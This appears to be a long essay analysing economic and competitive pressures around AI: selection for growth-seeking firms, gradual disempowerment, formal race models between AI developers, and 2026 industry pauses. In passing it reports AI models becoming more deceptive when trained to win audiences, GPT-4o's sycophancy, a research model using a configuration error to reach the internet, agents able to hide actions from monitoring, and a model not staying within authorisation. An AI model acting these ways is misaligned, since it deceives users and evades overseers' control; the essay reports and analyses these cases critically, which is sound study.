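Depreciation is the cost of wear on buildings and machines. Payments to owners include only the dividends and interest that reach households, because payments between firms cancel out. Pueyo follows economists who think that a firm's growth depends heavily on the earnings it retains. If they are right, economic selection favours firms that retain more, and every pound paid to a worker, a shareholder or a government slows a firm's growth.

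Oak and Elm are two invented firms that AI runs equally well. Each reinvests all the profit it retains, and its output and costs grow in proportion to its capital.

| | Oak | Elm |
|---|---|---|
| Capital at the start | 200 | 200 |
| Output | 100 | 100 |
| Wages | 50 | 50 |
| Depreciation and taxes | 20 | 20 |
| Dividends | 20 | 0 |
| Retained earnings | 10 | 30 |
| Growth per year | 5% | 15% |
| Capital after 20 years | 531 | 3,273 |

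After 20 years, Elm is about 6.2 times as large as Oak. Owners' dividends have fallen from 10 per cent of the firms' combined output to 2.8 per cent, although neither firm has changed its policy and nobody programmed an AI to cut dividends.

Pueyo expects the same pressure on wages, without assuming that everyone loses their job. People consist of common elements that nature recycles, while computers need scarce minerals, so it might stay cheaper to use people for some work. But their wages would fall to the minimum they need to live and work, and skilful advertising would keep them addicted to working and buying. Senior managers would lose their positions to AI. Shareholders' function was to decide where capital should go, but Pueyo notes that automated systems already carried out between half and two thirds of American share trading by the mid-2010s. If owners contribute nothing, he compares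 them to parasites. In nature, parasites tend to die young and persist by breeding fast, which shareholders can't do.

Bostrom answers this sort of pessimism by arguing that even a tiny share of an enormously rich economy would be a fortune. The example seems to support him, since Oak's dividends rise from 20 to 53. Pueyo replies that a small share is worth little if people must compete with firms for the same scarce things. The combined output of Oak and Elm has grown 9.5-fold. If the supply of energy is fixed and everybody spends the same fraction of their income on it, its price also rises 9.5-fold. The owners' 53 then buys about 28 per cent of the energy that their 20 bought before.

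A superintelligence would presumably find more energy, but Pueyo expects this to only postpone the problem, because even clean fusion power turns into heat. If the world's energy use grew by 10 per cent a year, it would be a hundred times today's level after 48 years. Unless the energy came from sunlight, the waste heat would then warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. More efficient machines wouldn't prevent this if firms used the savings to expand.

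### Customers, laws and owners

Somebody has to buy what Elm makes, and people on minimal wages can't buy much. Pueyo answers that firms would buy from one another. A mine would sell ore to a factory that builds mining machines, and the economy would grow without serving any purpose. The economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky argued in 1905 that capitalism could in principle carry on with a single worker left. That may be logically possible, but most firms today depend on household spending. They face a coordination failure, since each gains by cutting its wages but loses customers when the others do the same.

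Pueyo also deliberately leaves law out of the experiment. He thinks reform would be difficult because people increasingly depend on computers, because firms influence what people want, and because nobody knows how to write rules for software. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who made the last point in 2015. The European Union has since passed an AI Act, so legislators can write such rules, whether or not they work.

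Most importantly, the example leaves out the owners' ability to refuse. Elm's shareholders haven't lost anything. They own a company six times the size of Oak, and they can sell their shares or vote for a dividend. Berkshire Hathaway, the American holding company, has paid no dividend since 1967 and has made many of its shareholders very rich.

Pueyo's argument therefore also requires that firms with "no effective ownership", or firms owned only by other firms, outgrow the rest. OpenAI's history is evidence against this. It began as a non-profit and set up a for-profit company in 2019 because it needed more capital than donors would give. An ownerless firm can keep all its earnings, but it can't raise money by selling shares.

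Large firms have also kept paying their owners. According to the economist William Lazonick, companies in the American S&P 500 spent about 91 per cent of their profits between 2003 and 2012 on dividends and on buying back their own shares. This was a fairly neoliberal period, and shareholders did very well. Pueyo could reply that people still sat on the boards, and that selection would work differently once AI made better decisions than they did. But his conclusion about owners would then depend mainly on their losing control, and the bookkeeping doesn't explain why they would lose it.

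The answer depends largely on what the AI is aligned with. In Pueyo's scenario, the AI pursues the growth of the firm, a goal that he says would emerge from competition whatever the programmers chose. If an AI does what its owners want, they can tell it at any time to stop reinvesting and pay them. They would end up like Pueyo's parasites only if they first gave up the power to change its instructions. The thought experiment shows that an efficient, growing economy need not benefit anyone in it. It is much weaker as a forecast, and Pueyo calls the uncertainty vast.

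### Pueyo's remedy

Pueyo is hopeful because rich people, who can protect themselves from most environmental damage, couldn't protect themselves from a disaster caused by AI, so they have a selfish reason to support change. He expects very few to be convinced at first but hopes they will start a snowball effect.

His remedy is degrowth. Citizens would control markets democratically, without necessarily planning the whole economy, and would change what makes a firm grow. One tool he recommends is the *common good balance sheet*, promoted by the Austrian writer Christian Felber, which scores a firm's social and environmental performance so that customers, lenders and public agencies can favour firms that do well. Pueyo suggests adding a score for dangerous software. If a bad score cut Elm's sales by a fifth and its costs stayed the same, its output would fall to 80 and it would retain 10, the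 same as Oak.

This would change the selection that Pueyo worries about. But his reasons for doubting reform apply here too, because firms that can shape what people want can also persuade them to ignore a score. It is also doubtful that the wealthy would be allies, since an owner gains from Elm's growth now and loses control, if at all, decades later. Pueyo says the change has to come before a point of no return, which might arrive well before superintelligence.

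It is also unclear why the remedy has to be degrowth. In 1936 the United States introduced a tax of up to 27 per cent on profits that companies didn't distribute. Businesses objected, and Congress dropped it within three years. A tax like that would cut Elm's growth from 15 to about 11 per cent, and a higher one would remove its advantage. The government could spend the revenue on anything, including growth.

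### Does AI inherit the aims of its economy?

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar argument to the AI that companies are building now. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues say that an economy that isn't aligned with human wellbeing and a healthy environment is unlikely to produce AI that is. They divide this "economic alignment problem" into five facets: the exponential growth of AI capabilities, unconstrained development, effects on growth and the environment, inequality and unemployment, and the loss of meaning and purpose.

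Their evidence for the five varies in quality. On capabilities, they calculate that AI will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years if the difficulty of the tasks it can complete keeps doubling every seven months. METR, which collected the underlying data, has since measured faster doubling. But difficulty here means how long a task would take a skilled person, and a system that can do tasks a thousand times as long is not obviously a thousand times as capable.

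Unconstrained development refers to *effective accelerationism*, a Silicon Valley movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible and trusts markets to guide it. O'Neill and colleagues describe the movement's ideas well but give little evidence that those ideas determine what AI companies do. They also warn that very fast growth would outweigh any environmental savings from efficiency. This is plausible if such growth happens, but the forecasts they collect range from a slight rise in GDP to explosive growth or human extinction. Economists mostly assume modest improvements on recent models, while AI researchers assume machines that can do almost any intellectual task.

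On unemployment, they quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who expects rich people to use AI to replace workers and adds, "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system." Their most original evidence is about meaning, and comes from a comparison of 417 occupations. On estimates from 2013, the jobs most open to automation tended to be less satisfying and less meaningful. On estimates from 2023, this relationship had weakened or even reversed, and teachers, therapists and senior executives were among those exposed. Exposed workers won't necessarily lose their jobs, but it now seems less likely that machines will take only the dull work.

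All five kinds of harm could come from AI that does exactly what somebody asked. O'Neill and colleagues go further, writing that by developing very capable AI in a growth economy, "we would be training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal". A superintelligence might then treat people as resources for its own expansion.

This doesn't follow from how training works. Chatbots are trained on ratings and coding agents on tests, and neither includes GDP. A government may want growth, and a company may want revenue. The company's managers may want a product that customers keep paying for, and its engineers choose scores that stand in for such a product. The coin experiment showed that training can fail to instil even the goal that engineers choose, so nobody should expect it to reliably instil a goal they never chose. Growth economies have also produced things that don't pursue growth,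 such as vaccines and solar panels.

An economy's aims probably reach AI mainly through instructions and commercial success, and much less through anything a model absorbs about growth. A company that depends on people using its chatbot for hours has a reason to reward flattery. A business can instruct an aligned agent to increase revenue, even if the agent hasn't inherited that aim. If customers keep the models that earn them money, developers will build more like them. A fair test of the stronger claim, that models absorb the economy's aims, would compare models from commercial and non-commercial developers to see whether the commercial ones pursue profit more when nobody has asked them to. O'Neill and colleagues' argument doesn't rest on such a comparison.

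They propose that AI should *satisfice*, or meet several thresholds at once without pushing any single aim to the extreme. They find it harder to imagine a paperclip disaster from an AI whose task is to give everyone enough within the planet's limits than from one that maximises GDP. That seems right for a system that follows its instructions sensibly. But an AI that has to make *sure* everyone has enough might still hoard, building up extra reserves in case the first ones are lost.

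### Institutions that no longer need people

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that people who worry about controlling AI forget to ask "who controls those who control the AI". He describes an extreme outcome that he considers possible rather than likely. The rich and powerful have always depended on other people's work, he argues, and industrial countries built welfare states partly to head off socialist revolutions. If AI and robots could produce goods and fight, elites would have less reason to support public education and no incentive to agree to a universal basic income. He also expects people to invest less in skills when machines outperform them. Human productivity would then fall while AI improved, and GDP might shrink.

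AI's owners fare far better in Carvalho's scenario than in Pueyo's. They cut their ties with the population and retire to isolated palaces. If Carvalho is right, Pueyo's hope of winning over the wealthy fails, because the wealthy aren't in danger. The record of dividends and share buybacks fits Carvalho's scenario better.

In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a broader process, *gradual disempowerment*, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI takes over the work those institutions needed them to do. This can happen without any AI rebelling, and every step can look sensible. A company might use AI to save money on accounts, a ministry might use it to answer letters faster, and a lonely person might turn to an AI companion that is always available to talk.

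Taxes show how the incentive could change. Suppose a government gets £80 of every £100 of revenue from people's work and spending. A school programme costs £4 and prevents that £80 from falling by a tenth, so it protects £8 of revenue. Later, AI companies supply £95 of every £100 and people supply only £5. The same programme now protects 50p, and a government that cared only about money would close it. AI could also give the state much more influence over people's beliefs and behaviour, which would make it harder for them to organise a protest. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this. They think the loss of power would be global and permanent and could end in human extinction.

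The closest real cases are states that live on oil instead of taxes. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), the political scientist Michael Ross argued that oil has helped authoritarian governments survive, especially since the 1970s. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no such general effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So a government that doesn't need taxes from its people may still serve them, at least if it had good institutions beforehand. But every oil state needs human soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse an order, and an AI state might not need them.

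The theory also has trouble explaining pensioners, who do little paid work but receive a lot of public money in rich countries. One explanation is that they vote and nearly everybody expects to be old one day. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners have this influence only because their political systems developed when governments needed workers. Both explanations predict generous pensions today. Their predictions would differ only if most people stopped working, and by then it might be too late to act on the answer.

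### Aligned systems in combination

Großmann doubts that alignment would be enough even if people kept their jobs. He claims that alignment isn't well defined, that nobody can guarantee it in general even for a clear target, and that achieving it wouldn't by itself make society safe.

For the first claim, Großmann argues that alignment can't be judged in hindsight. Suppose an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Its owners would have been delighted. If language models later did terrible harm, anyone who judged alignment by results would have to call that AI misaligned, although nobody could have foreseen the harm. People therefore have to set the target in advance. But their values conflict and change, and AI may help change them. Someone who has used a flattering assistant for ten years may come to see honest criticism as rude. Großmann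 calls this *performative target shift*.

He supports his second claim with the proofs about the limits of checking and with the problem of scale. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail a thousand times a day if people use it a billion times a day. Those failures would be a nuisance if they were bad cooking recipes, but even one might be a catastrophe if it gave someone working instructions for making a virus.

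The third claim rests on the idea that alignment doesn't "compose", meaning that aligned parts need not make an aligned whole. Suppose, for example, that 4,000 people drive to the same city. The motorway always takes 60 minutes, and a shorter road takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. Each driver's navigation app does what its user wants by recommending whichever road is quicker for that driver. All 4,000 cars end up on the short road, where the journey also takes 60 minutes. If half of them used the motorway, the other half would arrive in 40 minutes and nobody would arrive later.

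Großmann gives more harmful examples. Police who patrol a district record more crime there, and a program that learns from the records sends more police. This cycle can escalate even if all the records are accurate. AI also lets anyone write hundreds of legitimate objections or applications in an afternoon, which may overwhelm a public office that relied on people getting tired of paperwork.

He also cites experiments with groups of AI agents. Shen and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with multi-agent organisations, using models trained to follow the written principles of Anthropic's Claude. The organisations were better at achieving business goals but did worse on ethical criteria. Nakamura and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared goal and let them communicate privately. Some began to pursue conflicting goals, although talk of collusion didn't always lead to it. As Großmann concedes,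 none of these studies shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so the problems may have come from the agents as well as from their interactions.

Even if his third claim is correct, it means only that alignment doesn't guarantee a good outcome. People pursuing reasonable aims have long caused traffic jams, bank runs and more serious problems, and societies have responded with measures such as tolls and deposit insurance. AI may cause such problems faster than governments can respond, but that claim needs separate evidence.

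Whether alignment is enough also depends on whose interests the AI is aligned with. An app aligned with one driver sends that driver into the queue, whereas an app aligned with everybody's interests would spread the cars over both roads. But somebody has to say what everybody's interests are, which is the difficulty in Großmann's first claim. Aligning AI with broader interests would prevent more harm, but those interests are harder to define and agree on.

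### Asking aligned AI for help

If AI does what people want, they can use it to avoid these outcomes. A shareholder could ask it whether a new company rule would weaken her control. A voter could ask what a tax law is likely to do over 20 years, and the drivers' apps could coordinate to share the roads. Disempowerment would be gradual, so people would have many chances to notice it. Powerful people wouldn't have to cooperate, since each has a selfish reason to ask for advice and act on it.

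This is a very good reply to Pueyo, who describes owners unwittingly losing everything they own. It works less well against Carvalho, because owners with excellent advice would keep their power and might use it against everyone else. Other people would be safer if they had advisers as capable as those of companies and governments. Developers could also train AI to refuse to help anyone, even its owner, seize power, but such an AI would no longer simply do what its owner wants.

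Advice also doesn't guarantee action. Climate scientists have given advice for decades, and governments have often not followed it. Aligned AI could make agreements easier to draft and monitor, which might help with coordination failures. It would help less where one side gains from the harm, because that side would have an AI too.

A harder objection is that firms and states that wait for human decisions might lose to those that don't. How serious this is depends on how much waiting slows them down. If human oversight reduces a firm's growth by one percentage point, a rival that grows at 15 per cent instead of 14 is only 19 per cent larger after 20 years and 2.4 times as large after a century. That leaves plenty of time to change the rules. If oversight reduces growth by ten points, the two firms are in the position of Oak and Elm. The objection is more worrying for armies than for businesses,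 because even a small advantage might be decisive in a war.

Societies can also still choose their tax and ownership rules. Suppose people receive 60 per cent of an output of 100. If AI multiplies output by ten and their share falls to 10 per cent, they receive 100 instead of 60. They would be richer, unless energy or land became as scarce as Pueyo fears. A modest tax on AI companies could fund their 10 per cent share. Governments have already shared out income that takes little labour to earn. Since 1982 Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue.

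Carvalho would ask what makes a government keep paying. In 2016, when oil revenue had collapsed, Alaska's governor cut the dividend by about half, although every adult citizen who received it could vote. The scheme was still worth something, since people got a thousand dollars each, but the cut shows how easily a yearly payment can shrink. Shares in the companies or a constitutional right to part of the income would be harder to take away, and either will probably be easier for people to win while employers still need them.

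## Does competition make AI developers less careful?

Competition gives a company a reason to spend less time testing its products. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that analysts overlooked such pressures because they sorted the dangers of AI into only two groups, misuse and accidents. In cases of misuse, somebody uses AI to do harm, for example by faking a politician's voice. In an accident, a system does something its makers didn't intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, where a more decent user or a more careful engineer could have prevented it.

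Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a *structural* perspective for situations where the danger would be about the same even if one person behaved differently. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. The trains ran as intended, but their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and some historians think this helped turn a crisis into a general war.

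Structural pressures can also help cause an ordinary accident. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car's vision system, which commentators had blamed, detected her early enough for the car to stop. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that braking too readily would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

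Competition clearly contributed to the crash, but it is hard to say how much, because people also fear for their jobs in organisations that have no competitors. One manager could have insisted on the brake, so by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test the crash was partly an ordinary accident. Calling something "structural" can also excuse people too easily. In an online discussion, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah observed that the word suggests nobody in particular was in the wrong, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

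### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how competition could lead AI developers to cut corners on safety. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

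A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the hostility between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model's solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

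*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*),

and the teams take full precautions if this comes to 1 or more.

With two completely hostile teams (*n* = 2, *e* = 1) and µ = 2, the formula gives a safety level of 1, so there is no risk of disaster. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning from 50 to about 55 per cent. But its AI would fail one time in ten, so the team would be slightly worse off.

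If each team instead learns its own capability but not its rival's, each chooses a safety level of half its capability in equilibrium. A weak team takes more risk because it knows it will probably lose otherwise. The stronger team still wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3, and the chance of a disaster is one in three.

If both teams know both capabilities, the result depends on the leader's advantage, Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. It would find this worthwhile if the leader's safety were above

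*s* = Δ / *e*,

so the leader cuts its precautions to that level. With *e* = 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster, and a leader who is at least 1 ahead runs none. Averaged over all the possible gaps, the risk is 5/12, or about 42 per cent.

More information raises the risk because teams can then see when the race is close. If a team knows its rival is just behind, it also knows that cutting safety slightly could decide the race. Without any information, a team has to choose for the average case, in which a slightly lower safety level seldom changes who wins.

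The same formulas give the risk of disaster for other races, with µ still at 2:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full hostility | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half the hostility | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, full hostility | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams or increasing hostility between them leaves each of these races at least as dangerous as before. In other races, extra teams can make the race safer if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge.

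The model may make competition look worse than it is, because it assumes that precautions never help a team sell anything and that the first AI determines the entire outcome. It also lets each team choose only once, while real AI companies release a series of AI systems and can change course when a rival does.

### When rivals can watch and respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and if either firm gets ahead of it, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the only equilibrium is for both to race. At intermediate risk, both racing and both holding back are equilibria, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If the risk is high enough, racing is not an equilibrium, and a firm that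 is ahead will pause until safety research or its rival catches up.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI industry to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this is true only when the risk is low. When the risk is intermediate, the firms are more like the people at the concert, who would gladly sit down if everyone else did. So competition doesn't always make selfish firms reckless, but firms that underestimate the danger will race when they shouldn't.

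Information also has a different effect. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until they release a product, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes how, when the risk is high compared with profits, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals do. When monitoring is also poor, each holds out in the hope that the other will stop first.

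These results are consistent with the older model. If teams choose only once, information can show them how close the race is but can't help them enforce restraint. If they can respond to each other's choices, information also lets them catch a team that cheats. AI companies are closer to the second situation, so openness probably helps on balance. But publishing how capable everyone's models are, without any way to check who has slowed down, might increase the pressure to race without helping companies enforce restraint.

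In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much racing could affect the speed and danger of AI development. In his example, three companies develop AI from a system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human experts in every field. They take 18 months if they race and 69 months if a common rule sets the pace that is best for all three together. The chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent with racing and about 4 per cent with the rule.

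The companies race because each hopes to win the commercial prize and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates, which is an externality. How much each reason contributes depends on which is removed first, as in the poisoned river example. Removing the prize first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Averaged over both orders of removal, the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the gap.

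Gan's model shows what would follow if companies raced as hard as he assumes, but it can't show that they do. He took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half of their computing power on research. In the model, forcing every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, instead of 5 per cent, would cut the risk only from 75 to 54 per cent. If a single company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way, so the industry gets much less safety than it would from a rule that binds everyone.

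### Training AI to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what an AI learns when its developers train it to beat competitors. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for US congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. A model wrote two versions of each text, and twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with different life stories, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version and, in one of their two methods, also on the audience's comments. They instructed the models to be truthful.

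They then set each trained model against its untrained original and had a larger OpenAI model, GPT-4o, look for misleading or false claims. These are the results for the method that included the audience's comments:

| Task and model | Contests the trained model won | Misleading or false messages, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
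| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The campaign statements became more populist, with more talk of enemies attacking the Constitution.

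False claims became more common in five of the six rows and less common in the last. In the first row, Qwen's pitches became more misleading but sold hardly any better. Most of the rates are low. For example, Llama's misleading pitches rose from about 23 to 27 across the 1,024 products in the sales test. El and Zou's summary sounds more dramatic partly because it sometimes pairs a gain from one trained model with a harm from another. It puts a 6.3 per cent rise in sales beside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the version of Llama that gained 6.3 points became only 5.7 per cent more deceptive.

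The experiment's main weakness is that its audiences were simulated. El and Zou tested one result on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. They also repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and education instead of a life story. Misleading sales pitches and populism rose again, but false claims in the campaign statements didn't rise on average. On social media, three of the four trained models made fewer false claims than before training. Simulated customers also can't find out that the watch case isn't silicone and leave a bad review.

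A deeper problem with treating the experiment as evidence about competition is that El and Zou changed what the models were trained to do, but not how many competitors they had. A state broadcaster with no rivals could train a model on audience approval and get the same exaggerations. As with the boat race, the score was a poor substitute for what people wanted. Competition matters if it makes companies more likely to choose such scores. That seems plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

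OpenAI had similar trouble with real users. On 25 April 2025 it began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. In one widely shared exchange, the model praised a user for coming off medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training score, which weakened the part of the score that had limited flattery.

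Users in a trial before the launch had seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's own testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It later called this the wrong decision. Rivalry may have made OpenAI less willing to wait, but the company's account doesn't establish that. The quick withdrawal is evidence that concern for its reputation can also make a company more careful, at least about faults that users can see and complain about, unlike a deception they haven't noticed.

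### Promises and appeals

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models if it didn't have adequate safeguards for them. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

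This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts for teams that know one another's capabilities, where the leader can be as careful as its lead allows. It is good evidence that competition can lead a company to drop a promise its competitors haven't made. It isn't evidence that Anthropic had already taken a particular risk it would otherwise have avoided, because changing a rule about pauses is different from skipping a pause.

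Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described the pressure a month earlier in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. In a passage Lockwood quotes in his online notes, Amodei wrote that he expected the commercial race to heat up and make it harder to focus on the danger of AI acting on its own. He thought legislation was the only solution. In the same essay, he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable".

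Many of the people who build AI wanted to make a slowdown possible. In late July 2026, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among those who signed. According to the statement, companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of AI development. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that they are asking the government to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one.

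By September Amodei had changed his mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly, and that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make the dangers worse. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he changed his position because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown what agents might do on a larger scale. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment.

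Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also supported the appeal but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

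OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had gone further a little earlier. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his statement that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until companies shared a safety standard.

A company that calls for a common rule gives up very little until somebody adopts the rule. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it, and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company might hope that a common limit would keep it ahead, but Altman, whose company Karpf describes as losing to Anthropic, agreed with the proposal. His agreement fits Fudenberg and Koh's intermediate case, in which both firms would rather hold back together,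 somewhat better than it fits a plan to protect the leader.

Even companies that all want to slow down may not be free to agree to it. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, because such agreements usually hurt customers. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation. But Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump had rejected a slowdown in September, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

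### Pauses and a shelved release

Some AI companies paused some of their work in 2026. Axios reports that by the end of July, Altman had said the Hugging Face incident forced OpenAI to pause model training. For two weeks, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares models for release, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It also kept its largest planned run of such training on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

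OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet on 20 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and barred access to the internet. It resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, so the pause lasted at most eleven days.

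OpenAI risked falling behind during these interruptions, which show that a company can stop briefly without waiting for its rivals. It is less clear that OpenAI acted against its commercial interests, since agents that break into other companies also put off customers. Anthropic paused some of its work a few months after dropping its promise to pause, so its policy was a poor guide to what it would do.

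The pauses were also short. OpenAI's two-week pause and its September pause add up to less than four weeks, whereas the common rule in Gan's example adds 51 months. Repairing security is useful, but it is different from slowing down so that alignment research can catch up. The pauses also ended too soon to show what a company would do if a rival began taking its customers during a pause.

In a review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but The Straits Times reports that the evaluators hadn't verified the repairs. The episode supports Amodei's case for permanent evaluators, who could check such repairs.

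OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because a new model brings in customers and a delay gives rivals time to win them. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that the company gave up a public release planned for October after internal tests in which the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

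Still, a company can shelve a release and continue the research, as Musk suggested companies would. It might use the unreleased model to help build the next one. Customers would be safer from that model, but rivals would find it harder to tell whether OpenAI had slowed down or only stopped showing its progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that uncertainty gives each firm less reason to hold back.

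## Is capitalism the cause, or would other systems take the same risks?

The leading American AI companies face pressure from both investors and rivals, so it is hard to tell which makes them hurry. In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) blamed the pursuit of profit and summed up the conflict as "capitalism versus humanity".

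### Private gains and shared risks

Lovely starts from the companies' goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system at least as good as people at almost any intellectual task. For an employer, an obedient AGI would be an ideal worker that never tires and earns no wages. The company that sells it could become enormously rich, while much of the danger would fall on people who never agreed to bear it, making the danger an externality like the waste water from the paper mill.

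Suppose investors put £10 billion into a system that will either succeed or cause a catastrophe. Success earns them £200 billion and gives everyone else benefits worth £800 billion. A catastrophe costs them their £10 billion and does £50 trillion of damage to others. If *q* is the chance of catastrophe, the investors come out ahead on average when

200 × (1 − *q*) > 10 × *q*,

which is true for any *q* below about 95 per cent. Counting everybody's gains and losses, the project is worthwhile only if *q* is below about 2 per cent.

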